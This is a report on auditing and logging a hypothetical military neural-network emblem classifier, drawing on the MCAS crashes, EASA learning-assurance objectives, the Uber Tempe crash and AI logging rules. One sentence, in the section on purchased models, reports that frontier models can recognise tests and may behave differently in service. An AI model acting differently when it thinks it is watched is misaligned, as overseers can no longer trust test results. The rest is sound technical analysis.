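The reviewers treated MCAS as an example of the risk of errors in requirements and design, and didn't trace the accidents to a coding mistake. Perfect MC/DC results could have shown that the tests had exercised the logic of Revision E, but not that Revision E was safe. So readable code doesn't guarantee a sound record. The certification trace was still useful, though. The reviewers could tell where the safety analysis had stopped only because Boeing had numbered its revisions and kept them.

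### What the flight recorders showed

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, helped its Indonesian counterpart download and analyse the flight data and cockpit voice recorders.

The left and right angle-of-attack readings differed by about 21 degrees from the take-off run until the end of the recording. Soon after the flaps retracted fully, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds, moving the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units. A unit is about one degree, so this single activation moved the stabiliser more than twice as far as Boeing had assumed it would before a pilot responded. The pilots trimmed the nose back up, but only to 4.7 units, and MCAS activated repeatedly during the flight.

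Investigators couldn't tell from the data alone why a faulty sensor had moved the stabiliser. They also needed to know how MCAS worked, which they could find out because people had written its rules. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor error and MCAS activation.

The Lion Air aircraft had had the same problem on its previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. That crew stopped MCAS by switching off the electric stabiliser trim. After landing they reported some malfunctions, but they didn't mention the switch or the stall warning that had been shaking the left control column. The flight data recorder had captured the whole episode, but the pilots who flew the aircraft the next morning had only the maintenance log.

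## Where does that audit trail break for a neural network, and what replaces it?

The emblem classifier's software has two parts, a short program that does the arithmetic and a much larger file of weights. A certification trace works well enough for the program, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit:
        total := b
        for each input:
            total := total + weight * input
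        if total < 0 then total := 0
if score >= 0.5 then show_warning
```

An auditor could link every line of the program to a requirement, such as "run the approved model on each frame" or "warn the operator at 0.5 or above". But nothing in the program is about red crosses, and the same lines would detect tanks or cats with a different file of weights. The trace breaks at the weights, in both directions. If an auditor asks which requirement justifies the weight −0.082, the best available answer is that training produced it. Nor can the auditor start from the requirement to recognise the emblem and find the particular weights that fulfil it, because nearly all of them contribute.

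The requirement "recognise the emblem" is also incomplete, because someone still has to decide whether a cross counts if it is half hidden by dust, faded or on a shop sign. The horn's requirement, "less than 500 feet above the ground and gear not locked down", covers every height and gear position. The engineers could tighten the emblem requirement to "warn when a red cross at least 8 pixels wide is at least half uncovered", but they still couldn't write low-level requirements for telling which pixels belong to a cross. If they could, they wouldn't need a neural network. So they collect thousands of labelled images, and the labels largely serve as a specification, but only for those images.

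The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), made the same point more generally in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. It said that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements", the method engineers use to develop conventional systems.

### Full coverage from two frames

Two frames would be enough for the program above to satisfy DO-178C's structural coverage measures. A single ordinary frame runs every line except perhaps the warning. It also produces both outcomes of every decision except the one in the last line, because it gives some units a negative total and others a positive one. The last line needs one frame that scores at least 0.5 and one that scores less. Each decision has only one condition, so the same two frames also achieve MC/DC, the measure that DO-178C reserves for the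 most critical software.

Coverage measures which lines of code ran, and those lines are the same whatever the network has learned. Coverage would still be 100% if the network scored both frames wrongly. It would also be 100% with the weights of a cat detector, once the testers had found a frame on each side of the threshold.

Code coverage was useful for the horn because it could reveal a forgotten line that silenced the warning. A neural network can have a similar hidden fault. If most of the training images with red crosses also contained white tents, the network may have learned to respond partly to tents, and it might then give a warning over a campsite. No line of code deals with tents, so testers can't find this fault by looking for lines that never ran.

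A stricter measure could treat each unit's choice between zero and its total as a separate branch. But a network with only 1,000 units has up to

$$2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}$$

combinations of such choices, and each test frame exercises one of them.

### EASA's replacement

EASA's main answer is learning assurance, which it described in March 2024 in Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning. Learning assurance is evidence that the developer managed the data and the training well enough for people to trust the result. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side, code at the bottom and tests going up the right. EASA adds a second V in the middle for data and training, which makes a W. Conventional methods still apply to the system around the network and to the program that runs it.

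The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, so it would cover the emblem classifier. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not yet definitive guidance. EASA regulates civil aviation, so the paper doesn't bind Australian Defence. But it is still the most detailed public account of what a development record for a neural network in an aircraft should contain, and a contractor could use its numbered objectives.

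The developer first defines the conditions in which the system has to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats this definition as central to learning assurance. For the classifier, it might include the height of the aircraft, the height of the sun, the width of the emblem in pixels, the share of the emblem that dust covers, and the blur from vibration. Each parameter gets a range, and one range can depend on another. EASA separates the operating domain of the whole system from that of the learned part, which may be narrower. The aircraft might fly at any hour, while the developer vouches for the classifier only when the sun is at least 15 degrees above the horizon.

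With that limit on file, an investigator could see at once whether the missed ambulance was in a frame the classifier was never meant to handle. But the limit is a design decision, and EASA accepts that requirements created by design decisions may not trace back to higher-level ones. The developer must show that it validated these requirements and passed them to the safety engineers (DA-08 and DA-09), as with the horn's behaviour when the height sensor fails. For example, if the team chose 15 degrees because it had no images from earlier in the morning, the people who plan dawn flights need to be told.

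### Counting the images

A neural network learns from data much of what a programmer would have written as rules, so EASA asks for detailed data records. These have to show where each image came from, who or what labelled it and under what instructions, and every later change, such as cropping. Anyone should be able to trace a data set back to its sources and repeat each step.

The developer splits the images into a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to choose between versions of the model, and a test set to measure the final model's performance. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no images with the other two, because a network can do well on images used to develop it and still do poorly on new ones.

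To check whether the data cover the operating domain, EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the images in each. One cell might hold frames with low sun, heavy dust and a small emblem. The number of cells grows very fast. With ten parameters, each split into four ranges, there are

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

cells, and a set of 50,000 images would leave at least 95% of them empty.

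EASA therefore asks for something more modest when it comes to measuring performance, which is that the tests cover all pairs of parameters (LM-16). Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has $4 \times 4$ combinations of ranges, so there are

$$45 \times 16 = 720$$

combinations to cover. Each test image covers 45 of them at once. This saves effort in much the same way as MC/DC does for conventional code. Unlike MC/DC, however, it says nothing about how the parts of the program affect the result, and it can miss combinations of three. The tests could include low sun with dust, dust with a small emblem, and low sun with a small emblem, but never all three in the same frame, which is roughly what the aircraft saw.

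The parameters also include only those that somebody thought of. EASA concedes that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images", and that experts must judge case by case whether a data set is complete. The MCAS reviewers found a similar gap in conventional software, where nobody had properly analysed the low-speed cases. With a neural network, there are many more cases that somebody might forget.

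### Training it again

EASA will not accept systems that keep learning in service, so the certified model must be frozen. The developer must record the network's architecture, the training settings, the software and hardware used, and how the loss fell during training.

The developer must also provide evidence that the training process is reproducible (LM-07). This could mean that repeating the training gives identical weights. That is possible in principle if the developer saves the random starting values, the order of the images and the exact software, although some hardware adds numbers in a varying order and gives slightly different totals. EASA's explanation suggests a looser meaning, in which the developer chooses a type of model complex enough to fit the data but not so complex that the result varies greatly from one training sample to another. Under a further objective (LM-11), the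 developer assesses how far the result depends on things like labelling errors and random starting values.

These objectives are about the network's overall performance, and a single frame can be much less stable. Suppose the team trains the classifier four times on the same images, changing only the random starting values:

| Training run | Emblems missed in testing | Score for the ambulance frame |
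|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 4.2% | 0.63 |

The figures are invented, but networks that do equally well on average often disagree about unusual inputs. Two of the four networks would have warned the operator about the ambulance and two would not, yet a reviewer would have good reason to call this training process reproducible. Part of the reason for the miss would be the random numbers the team started with, which no document about requirements or data would contain.

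### What the tests can promise

Next, the developer measures the trained model on the test set (LM-09) and checks it against its requirements (LM-10), including an analysis to confirm that every requirement has a test. The links between requirements and tests therefore remain, but the requirements now have to be statistical, such as "miss no more than 5% of emblems in the operating domain".

A test result is only a sample, so EASA also asks for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the model might do on new images than on those used in development (LM-04). One classic formula in the concept paper is

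$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The number $d$, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the type of model is: it is the size of the largest set of examples that such a model could fit under every possible labelling. Suppose $d$ is a million, which is modest for a network with millions of weights, and $\delta$ is 1%. With ten million training images, the gap could be as large as

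$$\sqrt{\frac{10^6 \times \ln 20 + \ln 100}{10^7}} \approx 0.55$$

Under this bound, a network that got 2% of its training images wrong could get 57% of new ones wrong. Even with a billion training images, the bound would allow a gap of up to 9 percentage points between the two error rates. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

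The better option for now is a large, separate test set. A bound based on one doesn't depend on how complex the model is. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 test images are enough to put the true error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of the measured one, again with a 1% chance of being wrong:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.015$$

This guarantee is useful, but it holds only if the test images are a random sample of what the aircraft will see. If the team took most of them over clean European roads, it doesn't apply to a dusty front line. It also covers only the average across all conditions. Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 images show a dusty emblem in low sun, and the network misses 4 of those. The measured miss rate in those conditions is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. An officer who read only the overall figure wouldn't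 know that the classifier did so badly there.

Two further objectives are more relevant to individual frames. For stability (LM-12), the developer makes small changes to the input like those that occur in operation, such as sensor noise, and records how much the output changes. For robustness (LM-13), the developer tests adverse conditions like fog and snow, inputs from outside the operating domain, and inputs designed to fool the network. A team could take frames with clean emblems, add simulated dust in steps and record the scores. If the typical score fell from 0.9 to 0.4 by the time dust covered a third of the cross, an investigator would have good reason to suspect dust in the ambulance case.

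Mathematical proof can help a little. For a given frame, software can sometimes prove that changing any of its pixels by less than a certain amount would not suppress a warning. EASA notes that such methods seem to be limited to local evaluations for now, so a proof about one frame does not carry over to the next.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

After testing, the developer writes a description of the trained model (LM-15), and programmers use it to build the version that will run on the aircraft. At this point something like the ordinary certification trace resumes. The programmers have to reproduce a fixed calculation, which they can do without knowing what a red cross looks like, and DO-178C-style methods suit that job well. However, EASA says that some hardware, including the graphics processors that many networks run on, will need new guidance.

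The conversion can still introduce errors. To save memory, engineers often store each weight with fewer digits, so −0.082 might become −0.08. One such change hardly matters, but millions of them could lower a score from 0.51 to 0.49 and remove a warning. EASA wants the developer to assess rounding that affects the model's behaviour as part of the training process, and then to verify that later conversions have not harmed the properties it tested (IMP-06). The developer sets a tolerance for changes in the score. If the tolerance is 0.02, a frame that scores between 0.48 and 0.52 in the laboratory might or might not trigger a warning in the air. The ambulance frame, at 0.31, is too far from the threshold for rounding to be the explanation, so an investigator with the conversion records could rule rounding out.

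EASA also wants configuration control over all of this, including the data sets and the tools that transformed them. A developer who changes the model after seeing its test results may need a new test set, because the old one is no longer independent. After the ambulance incident, for example, the obvious remedy is to add images of dusty emblems to the training set, but the team could not then use the same images to show that version 4 is better than version 3.

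The remaining objectives concern explanation and recording. The developer must identify who needs explanations, such as engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, and document methods for providing them (EXP-01 to EXP-03). EASA calls this a key area of current research and accepts that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. In operation, the system should report a confidence level and monitor whether its inputs are still within the operating domain (EXP-04 and EXP-05). It should also output the data people need to explain its behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). With a simple check on the height of the sun, the operator could have known that the classifier was working outside its tested conditions, and so that the lack of a warning meant little. A check for dust would be harder and might need its own neural network.

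### An investigator with a complete file

Suppose the contractor did all this and the investigator has the whole file on the classifier. The ambulance was inside the operating domain. The training set had 50,000 images, but only 30 showed dusty emblems in low sun, and annotators had wrongly labelled 6 of those "no emblem". In testing, the network missed 4 of 20 such emblems, and simulated dust lowered its scores. The officer who accepted the classifier into service had signed a document that included this 20% miss rate.

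From the file, the investigator can say how the developer produced the classifier, that it had a known weakness in these conditions, and who accepted that weakness. The investigator can also see that correcting the labels and collecting more dusty images could remedy it. The file meets one of MEAID's demands, for a record of theories, assumptions, data, training, testing and evaluation, about as well as anything could.

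The file does not show why the network scored the frame 0.31. Dust and low sun can't fully explain it, because the network recognised 16 of the 20 similar emblems in testing. The position of the cross on the roof may have mattered, or a shadow across it that nobody had thought to make a parameter. The investigator also can't tell from the file whether the network would have scored the frame higher without the wrong labels. Retraining with correct labels would test this fairly only if the team did it many times, since the random starting values alone can move the score by 0.3.

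With conventional software, the investigator could usually use the same file to find the line of code responsible. A neural network's development record lets the investigator draw conclusions about types of frame. That may be what matters for quite a few purposes, such as deciding whether to withdraw the classifier or whether anyone ignored a known risk.

Few contractors will have a file this good, because most don't train networks from scratch. They adapt a model that someone else trained on general images, which EASA notes is common in computer vision. EASA then applies its data objectives to the images used for the adaptation. When a developer buys a finished model and uses it unchanged, most of those objectives apply only to the test set, and the developer can rely on the supplier's documents for much of the training record. If those documents are inadequate, EASA wants the developer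 to meet the training objectives itself, which would be very hard without the supplier's help. MEAID makes no such allowance for purchased models and calls on Defence to record an AI's data and training wherever the AI came from. For frontier models, even the test results may be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute has found that such models can identify a situation as a possible test, and a model that does so may behave differently in service.

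### Rules still in draft

Europe's rules for learning assurance are unfinished, so nobody can yet certify a neural network against them. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until 10 March 2026. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

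A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) dated it to 2026, but Ryan still described it as forthcoming. EASA (2026) has also published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and advanced automation that may operate with no person present. Comments on Issue 03 closed in August.

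The industry standard is also late. EUROCAE, a European standards body, is writing it with the American body SAE, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. The target for publication was June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the supporting information and worked use cases are not due until June 2027.

Not everyone in aviation accepts the approach. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decision-making. The emblem classifier would probably fail that test, because an engineer can track every multiplication without understanding the processing. EASA would allow such systems within limits. It told Halldale that its proposal would at first cap how critical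 an AI system's function can be, and would bar safety-related systems from learning in operation. The cap suggests that EASA considers learning assurance weaker evidence than a full certification trace, at least for now, and that seems right.

DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, does not seem to have published an equivalent for machine learning. It lets developers adapt other standards if it is satisfied with the result, so a contractor could propose a plan based on EASA's objectives, though those objectives may change. But EASA, like DO-178C, scales its objectives to how critical the system is, and a missed ambulance doesn't endanger the aircraft, so neither regulator's approach would necessarily produce the file the investigator needs. If Defence wants that file, it will probably have to ask for it in the contract.

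## What can be recorded while the system operates?

The contractor finishes most of the development record before the classifier's first flight. To find out what happened on the morning of the missed ambulance, an investigator also needs an event log, which the aircraft and the operator's workstation write as they run. Logging a neural network is little harder than logging conventional software, because the program around the network already handles every frame and score and can save them without anyone having to understand the weights. As with other software, the difficulties are that there is too much data to keep and that people may have reasons to change it later.

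### An entry for one frame

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and the program writes an entry for each. For the frame that scored 0.31, the log might contain the following:

| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 06:42:17.300 UTC, frame 48,211 | Matching the frame with radio calls and other logs |
| Sensor input | Location and fingerprint of the stored frame, camera settings, aircraft position | Finding the exact image the network received |
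| Model version | Version 3, fingerprint of the weights file, threshold 0.5 | Checking that the aircraft carried the approved model |
| Output | Score 0.31, no warning | Establishing what the classifier did |
| Confidence | Sun 17° above the horizon, within the tested range | Judging how much the score was worth |
| Intermediate outputs | Vehicle track 17, first detected at 06:42:13, with its speed, heading and earlier scores | Seeing whether one frame was unusual or all of them scored low |
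| Operator's display | Camera feed in a small window, no warning | Knowing what the operator could have seen |
| Human actions | Operator labels track 17 "truck" at 06:42:31 | Establishing what the operator did, and when |
| Authorisation | Mission order, and the officer who approved version 3 for it | Linking the flight to the responsibility record |

The fingerprints are short codes that a program calculates from a file's contents. If a technician loads the wrong weights under the name "version 3", their fingerprint won't match the approved model's, even though the name does.

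The operator labels the vehicle 14 seconds after the frame, so the label would be a separate entry referring to track 17. The aircraft and the workstation also need synchronised clocks. If the workstation's clock ran 20 seconds slow, the operator would seem to have labelled the vehicle before it came into view.

Many programs write to a log only when something happens, such as a warning. A log like that would contain nothing about the ambulance, because the program failed to give a warning. The program therefore has to record low scores too, which means recording nearly every frame. It doesn't need to save the totals from the network's individual units, since anyone with the stored frame and the weights can recalculate them.

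The operator's display is the hardest field to fill in. A log can show what was on the screen but not whether the operator took it in. Gaetjens and colleagues found this problem when they applied MEAID to Allied IMPACT, a prototype command system. Operators could not acknowledge messages, so the logs could not show whether someone had missed a message or had been too busy to respond. The researchers thought it would be unreasonable to hold an operator accountable in that situation. An "acknowledge" button would help, but operators who have to press it hundreds of times a day will probably start pressing it without reading the messages.

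### Room for the video

A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes three bytes per pixel without compression. At 30 frames a second, that comes to

$$1920 \times 1080 \times 3 \times 30 = 186{,}624{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

every second, or about 187 MB. An hour of video would fill 672 GB, and a ten-hour flight 6.7 TB. A log entry might take a kilobyte. Thirty of those a second add up to 108 MB an hour, or about 1.1 GB for the whole flight. The aircraft could send the entries to the ground over a modest radio link as it flew, so they would survive a crash. Sending the uncompressed video would take about 1.5 gigabits a second.

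If the system kept only the entries, the record of the ambulance would be a score of 0.31, no warning, and an operator's report of a truck. The record could have been the same if the vehicle really had been a truck. When a hospital later complained that the aircraft had filmed its ambulance, nobody could check whether there was a red cross on the roof, how much dust covered it, or whether the operator should have noticed it. Nobody could run the model on the frame again either. If someone found a copy of the frame, the fingerprint could confirm that it was genuine, but nobody can rebuild an image from a fingerprint.

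Ordinary video compression might reduce the stream to about 1 MB a second, or 3.6 GB an hour, but it discards fine detail, such as a small, dusty emblem, and the altered pixels might produce a different score. The team could also save each image as the network received it. If the program first shrinks each frame to 200 by 200 pixels, each image takes 120,000 bytes, and an hour of them takes 13 GB. A person might not recognise an ambulance in an image that small, but the network would receive the same numbers as before. Keeping both versions would take about 17 GB an hour, a fortieth of the uncompressed video, and seems a sensible minimum.

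The aircraft could also hold the last hour of uncompressed video and permanently save part of it when triggered, for example by a score between 0.2 and 0.5. The ambulance would have triggered a save, but a red cross that the network missed completely, with a score of 0.02, would not. Because triggers tend to fail on the worst misses, the program should also save some frames at random. One full frame every ten seconds adds only 2.2 GB an hour, and reviewers could use those frames to estimate how often the classifier misses something and nobody complains.

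### Making alterations detectable

A log may make some of the people who control it look bad. After the ambulance incident, someone might want to change the score from 0.31 to 0.51 and claim that the operator ignored a warning. Engineers can't prevent such a change, but they can make it detectable by chaining the log entries together.

They use a hash function, the kind of calculation that produces the fingerprints above. A common one, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a number of 256 bits. If one character of the file changes, the result changes unpredictably, and there is no publicly known way to find a different file with the same result. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

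$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\ e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the new entry, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous fingerprint and $H$ is the hash function. With invented fingerprints, shortened to four characters, the chain might look like this:

| Frame | Score | Original fingerprint | After someone changes 0.31 to 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,210 | 0.29 | 9c1e | 9c1e |
| 48,211 | 0.31 | 47ab | e05d |
| 48,212 | 0.33 | b2f0 | 16c8 |

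The change affects every later fingerprint. A forger who controls the whole log could still recalculate the rest of the chain on a laptop in seconds, so someone outside the forger's control has to hold a copy of a later fingerprint. The aircraft could send its latest 32-byte fingerprint to a separate Defence office once a minute. An auditor could then recalculate the chain from the log and compare the results with the office's copies. Gaetjens and colleagues similarly advised keeping records separate from the command system, so that an attacker who got into one would find it harder to tamper with the other.

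A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it, so a faulty clock or a program designed to falsify records can produce a valid chain of false entries. Someone could also delete the entries made since the last copied fingerprint without being detected. If an auditor finds that the fingerprints don't match, the chain can't restore the original score, so the separate office also needs a copy of the log.

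### Two Australian systems

Gaetjens and colleagues judged that two logging modules in Allied IMPACT, taken together, "could potentially adequately comply" with a requirement for the system to record its decision-making processes and explain them. Provenance tracked changes to data. DARRT captured events during trials and let observers bookmark a moment, such as when an operator was struggling, and return to it later.

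For this to work, they wrote, someone would have to check that the modules recorded the right information, in a form that people could interpret and that would serve legal purposes. DARRT would also need reconfiguring, because its developers had designed it for tests and trials. Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019) report in *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* that DARRT stored performance measures, displayed the status of the vehicles and supported reviews after each mission. With records like these, the trial team could report that responses to intruders took about 100 seconds on average.

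Gaetjens and colleagues note that the system "does not utilise much machine learning". The Recommender, which suggested areas to search for threats, was the part most likely to use any. According to Pongracic and colleagues, it used simulated annealing, evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian learning. Simulated annealing searches for a good plan by making random changes to one, accepting changes that make it worse less and less often. Evolutionary algorithms search by repeatedly varying and combining the best plans so far. Bayesian learning updates probabilities as evidence comes in. An engineer can usually say what the numbers in these methods stand for, which is not true of a neural network's weights.

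An earlier design for the Recommender, in slides by Moy (2016), included deep-learning agents, some that would learn by watching and others by trying. Pongracic and colleagues don't list deep learning among the Recommender's methods, so the team may have dropped the idea or left it for later. Either way, the verdict on Provenance and DARRT applies to a system with readable logic.

The trial also showed that logs from different modules can conflict. Gaetjens and colleagues report that one module logged details of a weapons engagement that another module did not appear to have approved. An investigator with only one of those logs would not have seen the conflict and might have reached the wrong conclusion.

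DARRT also recorded information about its operators, and Gaetjens and colleagues could not tell from the trial report whether the operators had consented to having it kept and used. A log detailed enough to show what an operator was doing at a given minute is also a record of that operator's performance. Defence would have to decide who may use the log and for what purposes, and whether allies may see it if the system was built jointly with them.

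Athena AI, an Australian targeting aid, is much closer to the emblem classifier. It identifies protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts an operator that a person or object can't be a target. Roberson, Devitt and colleagues describe its development in an article that shares MEAID's main title. Under the traceability facet, they report that the team can trace every neural network to its training data, training parameters and metrics, results on unseen footage, and the requirements it had to pass. They add that "all decision logic is visible to the user", and give the probability of blast damage and the AI's confidence levels as examples.

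This answer is good, but it doesn't address what the system records while it operates. The first part describes a development record. The second describes a display, and a confidence level is one of the network's outputs, not its logic. The article describes no log of what Athena AI does in operation, although the company may well keep one. One of the article's authors works for the company, and several, including Devitt, come from the research centre that helped to design the product's legal and ethical support. If people this close to MEAID answer its traceability question without mentioning an event log, other contractors probably will too.

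### What the log showed in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was in control, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to supervise it. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data for the whole trip. The case is a clear example of how useful a good event log can be.

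The car's software detected objects, classified them and predicted where they would go. Systems like this typically rely on neural networks for much of the classification. The investigators worked mainly from the recorded outputs, which included the following:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
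| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Stationary and along the next lane, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the woman in plenty of time and tracked her until the crash, but its classification of her kept changing. The NTSB explains that whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without them, it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or cyclist normally would. It never predicted that she would walk across the road.

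The log also shows how much this mattered. At 2.6 seconds, the car was doing about 19.9 metres a second, and the software limited its own braking to 7 metres per second squared. The stopping distance at full braking is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 28 \text{ metres}$$

The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, which adds about 13 metres to the stopping distance. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact, so it could have stopped. When the software first detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed about 40 metres to stop and had about 22. The software then delayed braking for another second. Uber had designed it to do this because it was worried about false alarms, and the delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over.

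The investigators did not need to interpret the network's weights to find any of this. The log showed the classification changing, and they could learn the effect from Uber's design documents and engineers because people had written the rule that discarded earlier positions. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The log does not show why the system classified the same woman as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another, but the investigators could identify a serious flaw and a remedy without knowing that.

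This worked because the system passed its conclusions from one stage to the next and Uber recorded them. If the log had held only the final commands to the brakes and steering, investigators would have learned only that the car didn't brake in time, which they already knew. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may have no classifications to record. The emblem classifier has few. Its log could show the score rising and falling as the ambulance moved, but the failure happened inside the network, in the step from the image to the score.

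An inward-facing camera showed that the driver looked down at the centre console 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

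Investigators were more careful with footage from the outward-facing cameras. In the recordings, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but when investigators visited the site at the same time of night, they could see considerably better than the video suggested. An inquiry into a missed ambulance would need the same caution, because the stored frame may look clearer or murkier than it did on the operator's screen.

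The NTSB could compare Uber's data on the car's speed and movements with separate recordings from the car's own Volvo modules, and the two matched. It relied on data and a playback from Uber for the classifications. Nothing suggests that Uber altered them, but in a case like this a hash chain with a copy held outside the company would let investigators check that the records had not been changed. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before impact. Outsiders could test that claim only by re-running the software on the recorded sensor data.

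In Uber's design, a problem with data recording could make the automated system disengage suddenly and alert the driver. Defence could copy this feature by having the emblem classifier alert the operator when its log has stopped. Uber could also review its drivers' behaviour from the recordings, but the NTSB found that it rarely did so.

### Two crashes in 2024

Newer cars do not necessarily leave a better record. The NTSB (2026) reported on two fatal crashes in which cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Such driver-assistance systems also tend to use trained networks to recognise vehicles in camera images. No braking or steering by the driver or the system was recorded in the moments before either crash.

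That finding shows what the car and driver failed to do, but it doesn't by itself show whether the software failed to detect the vehicle ahead or detected it and ignored it. Software of this type may ignore stationary objects to avoid false alarms. Engineers would need a different fix in each case. In Tempe, the logged classifications were enough to answer the equivalent question.

The NTSB identified the lack of federal data-recording requirements for partial automation as a safety issue. In a letter to the American road safety regulator, the NTSB (2026) also raised the concern that manufacturers don't always know about crashes they are supposed to report. If a manufacturer doesn't know about a crash, it can't save the data before the car overwrites it. The NTSB therefore called for requirements on both crash data recording and automatic crash notification. Automatic notification would be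 of little use for the ambulance, because missing an emblem produces no jolt for a sensor to detect.

### Rules and standards

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known general rule on AI logging, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The recorded events should help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Companies that supply or use such systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

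Article 12 doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain. It gives a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A similar rule for the emblem classifier would require a record of each frame that produced a warning, but no record of the ambulance, because it produced no warning.

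The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it would not bind Australian Defence in any case. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

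UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires a time-stamped record of events such as the driver switching the system on or off, the system asking the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use this record to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. A record limited to those events would not have shown the changing classifications in the Tempe crash.

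Under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI, an organisation should decide when to log events, and should log them at least while the system is in use. ISO and IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging. It covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, and is meant for use alongside a risk management system. A contractor could use it as a framework, but someone who knows the mission would still have to specify that the log must include low scores, or that it must keep the frame as well as the score.

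### Recording an authorisation

The system's log also needs to be linked to the decisions people make using its output. The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that helped to identify targets in Gaza, shows why (The Cove, 2026). Journalists, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that personnel had approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military rejected the reporting and said the system was a database to aid human analysts. If a log recorded when each recommendation appeared, what material the analyst opened and when the recommendation was approved, anyone with access to the log could check the twenty-second figure.

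In the article's scenario, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model identifier and a flag for the data's provenance. The commander would acknowledge each of these four items by name before authorising the strike. Each unit would specify what document records this exchange. When time is very short, the commander would sign a checklist of the same four items.

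The flag would warn that the training data is of unknown origin or came from an ally, or that someone has recently updated the model. It wouldn't stop the strike, but it would change the paperwork and could trigger a review afterwards. In the article, a legal officer also asks whether the target can be distinguished as lawful using evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". The answer belongs in the record at least as much as the confidence score does.

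The procedure is easy to carry out, and it would record what the commander knew when deciding, which a machine's log can't. But a confidence score of 0.94 means little unless testing in conditions like those of the strike has shown that the model is right about 94% of the time when it gives that score. Acknowledging the score aloud may simply lead the commander to trust it more.

The four items also describe only what an AI has recommended. Suppose a commander later considers attacking the "truck" based on the operator's report. The emblem classifier has recommended nothing, so the operator has no confidence score to read out, and the commander may take the lack of a warning to mean that the vehicle is unprotected. A fifth item could fix this by listing the checks that found nothing, with their scores. The operator would then have to say that version 3 had checked for a protected emblem and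 given a highest score of 0.35, and the commander might ask what that score meant in low sun and dust.

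## Can a decision be replayed afterwards?

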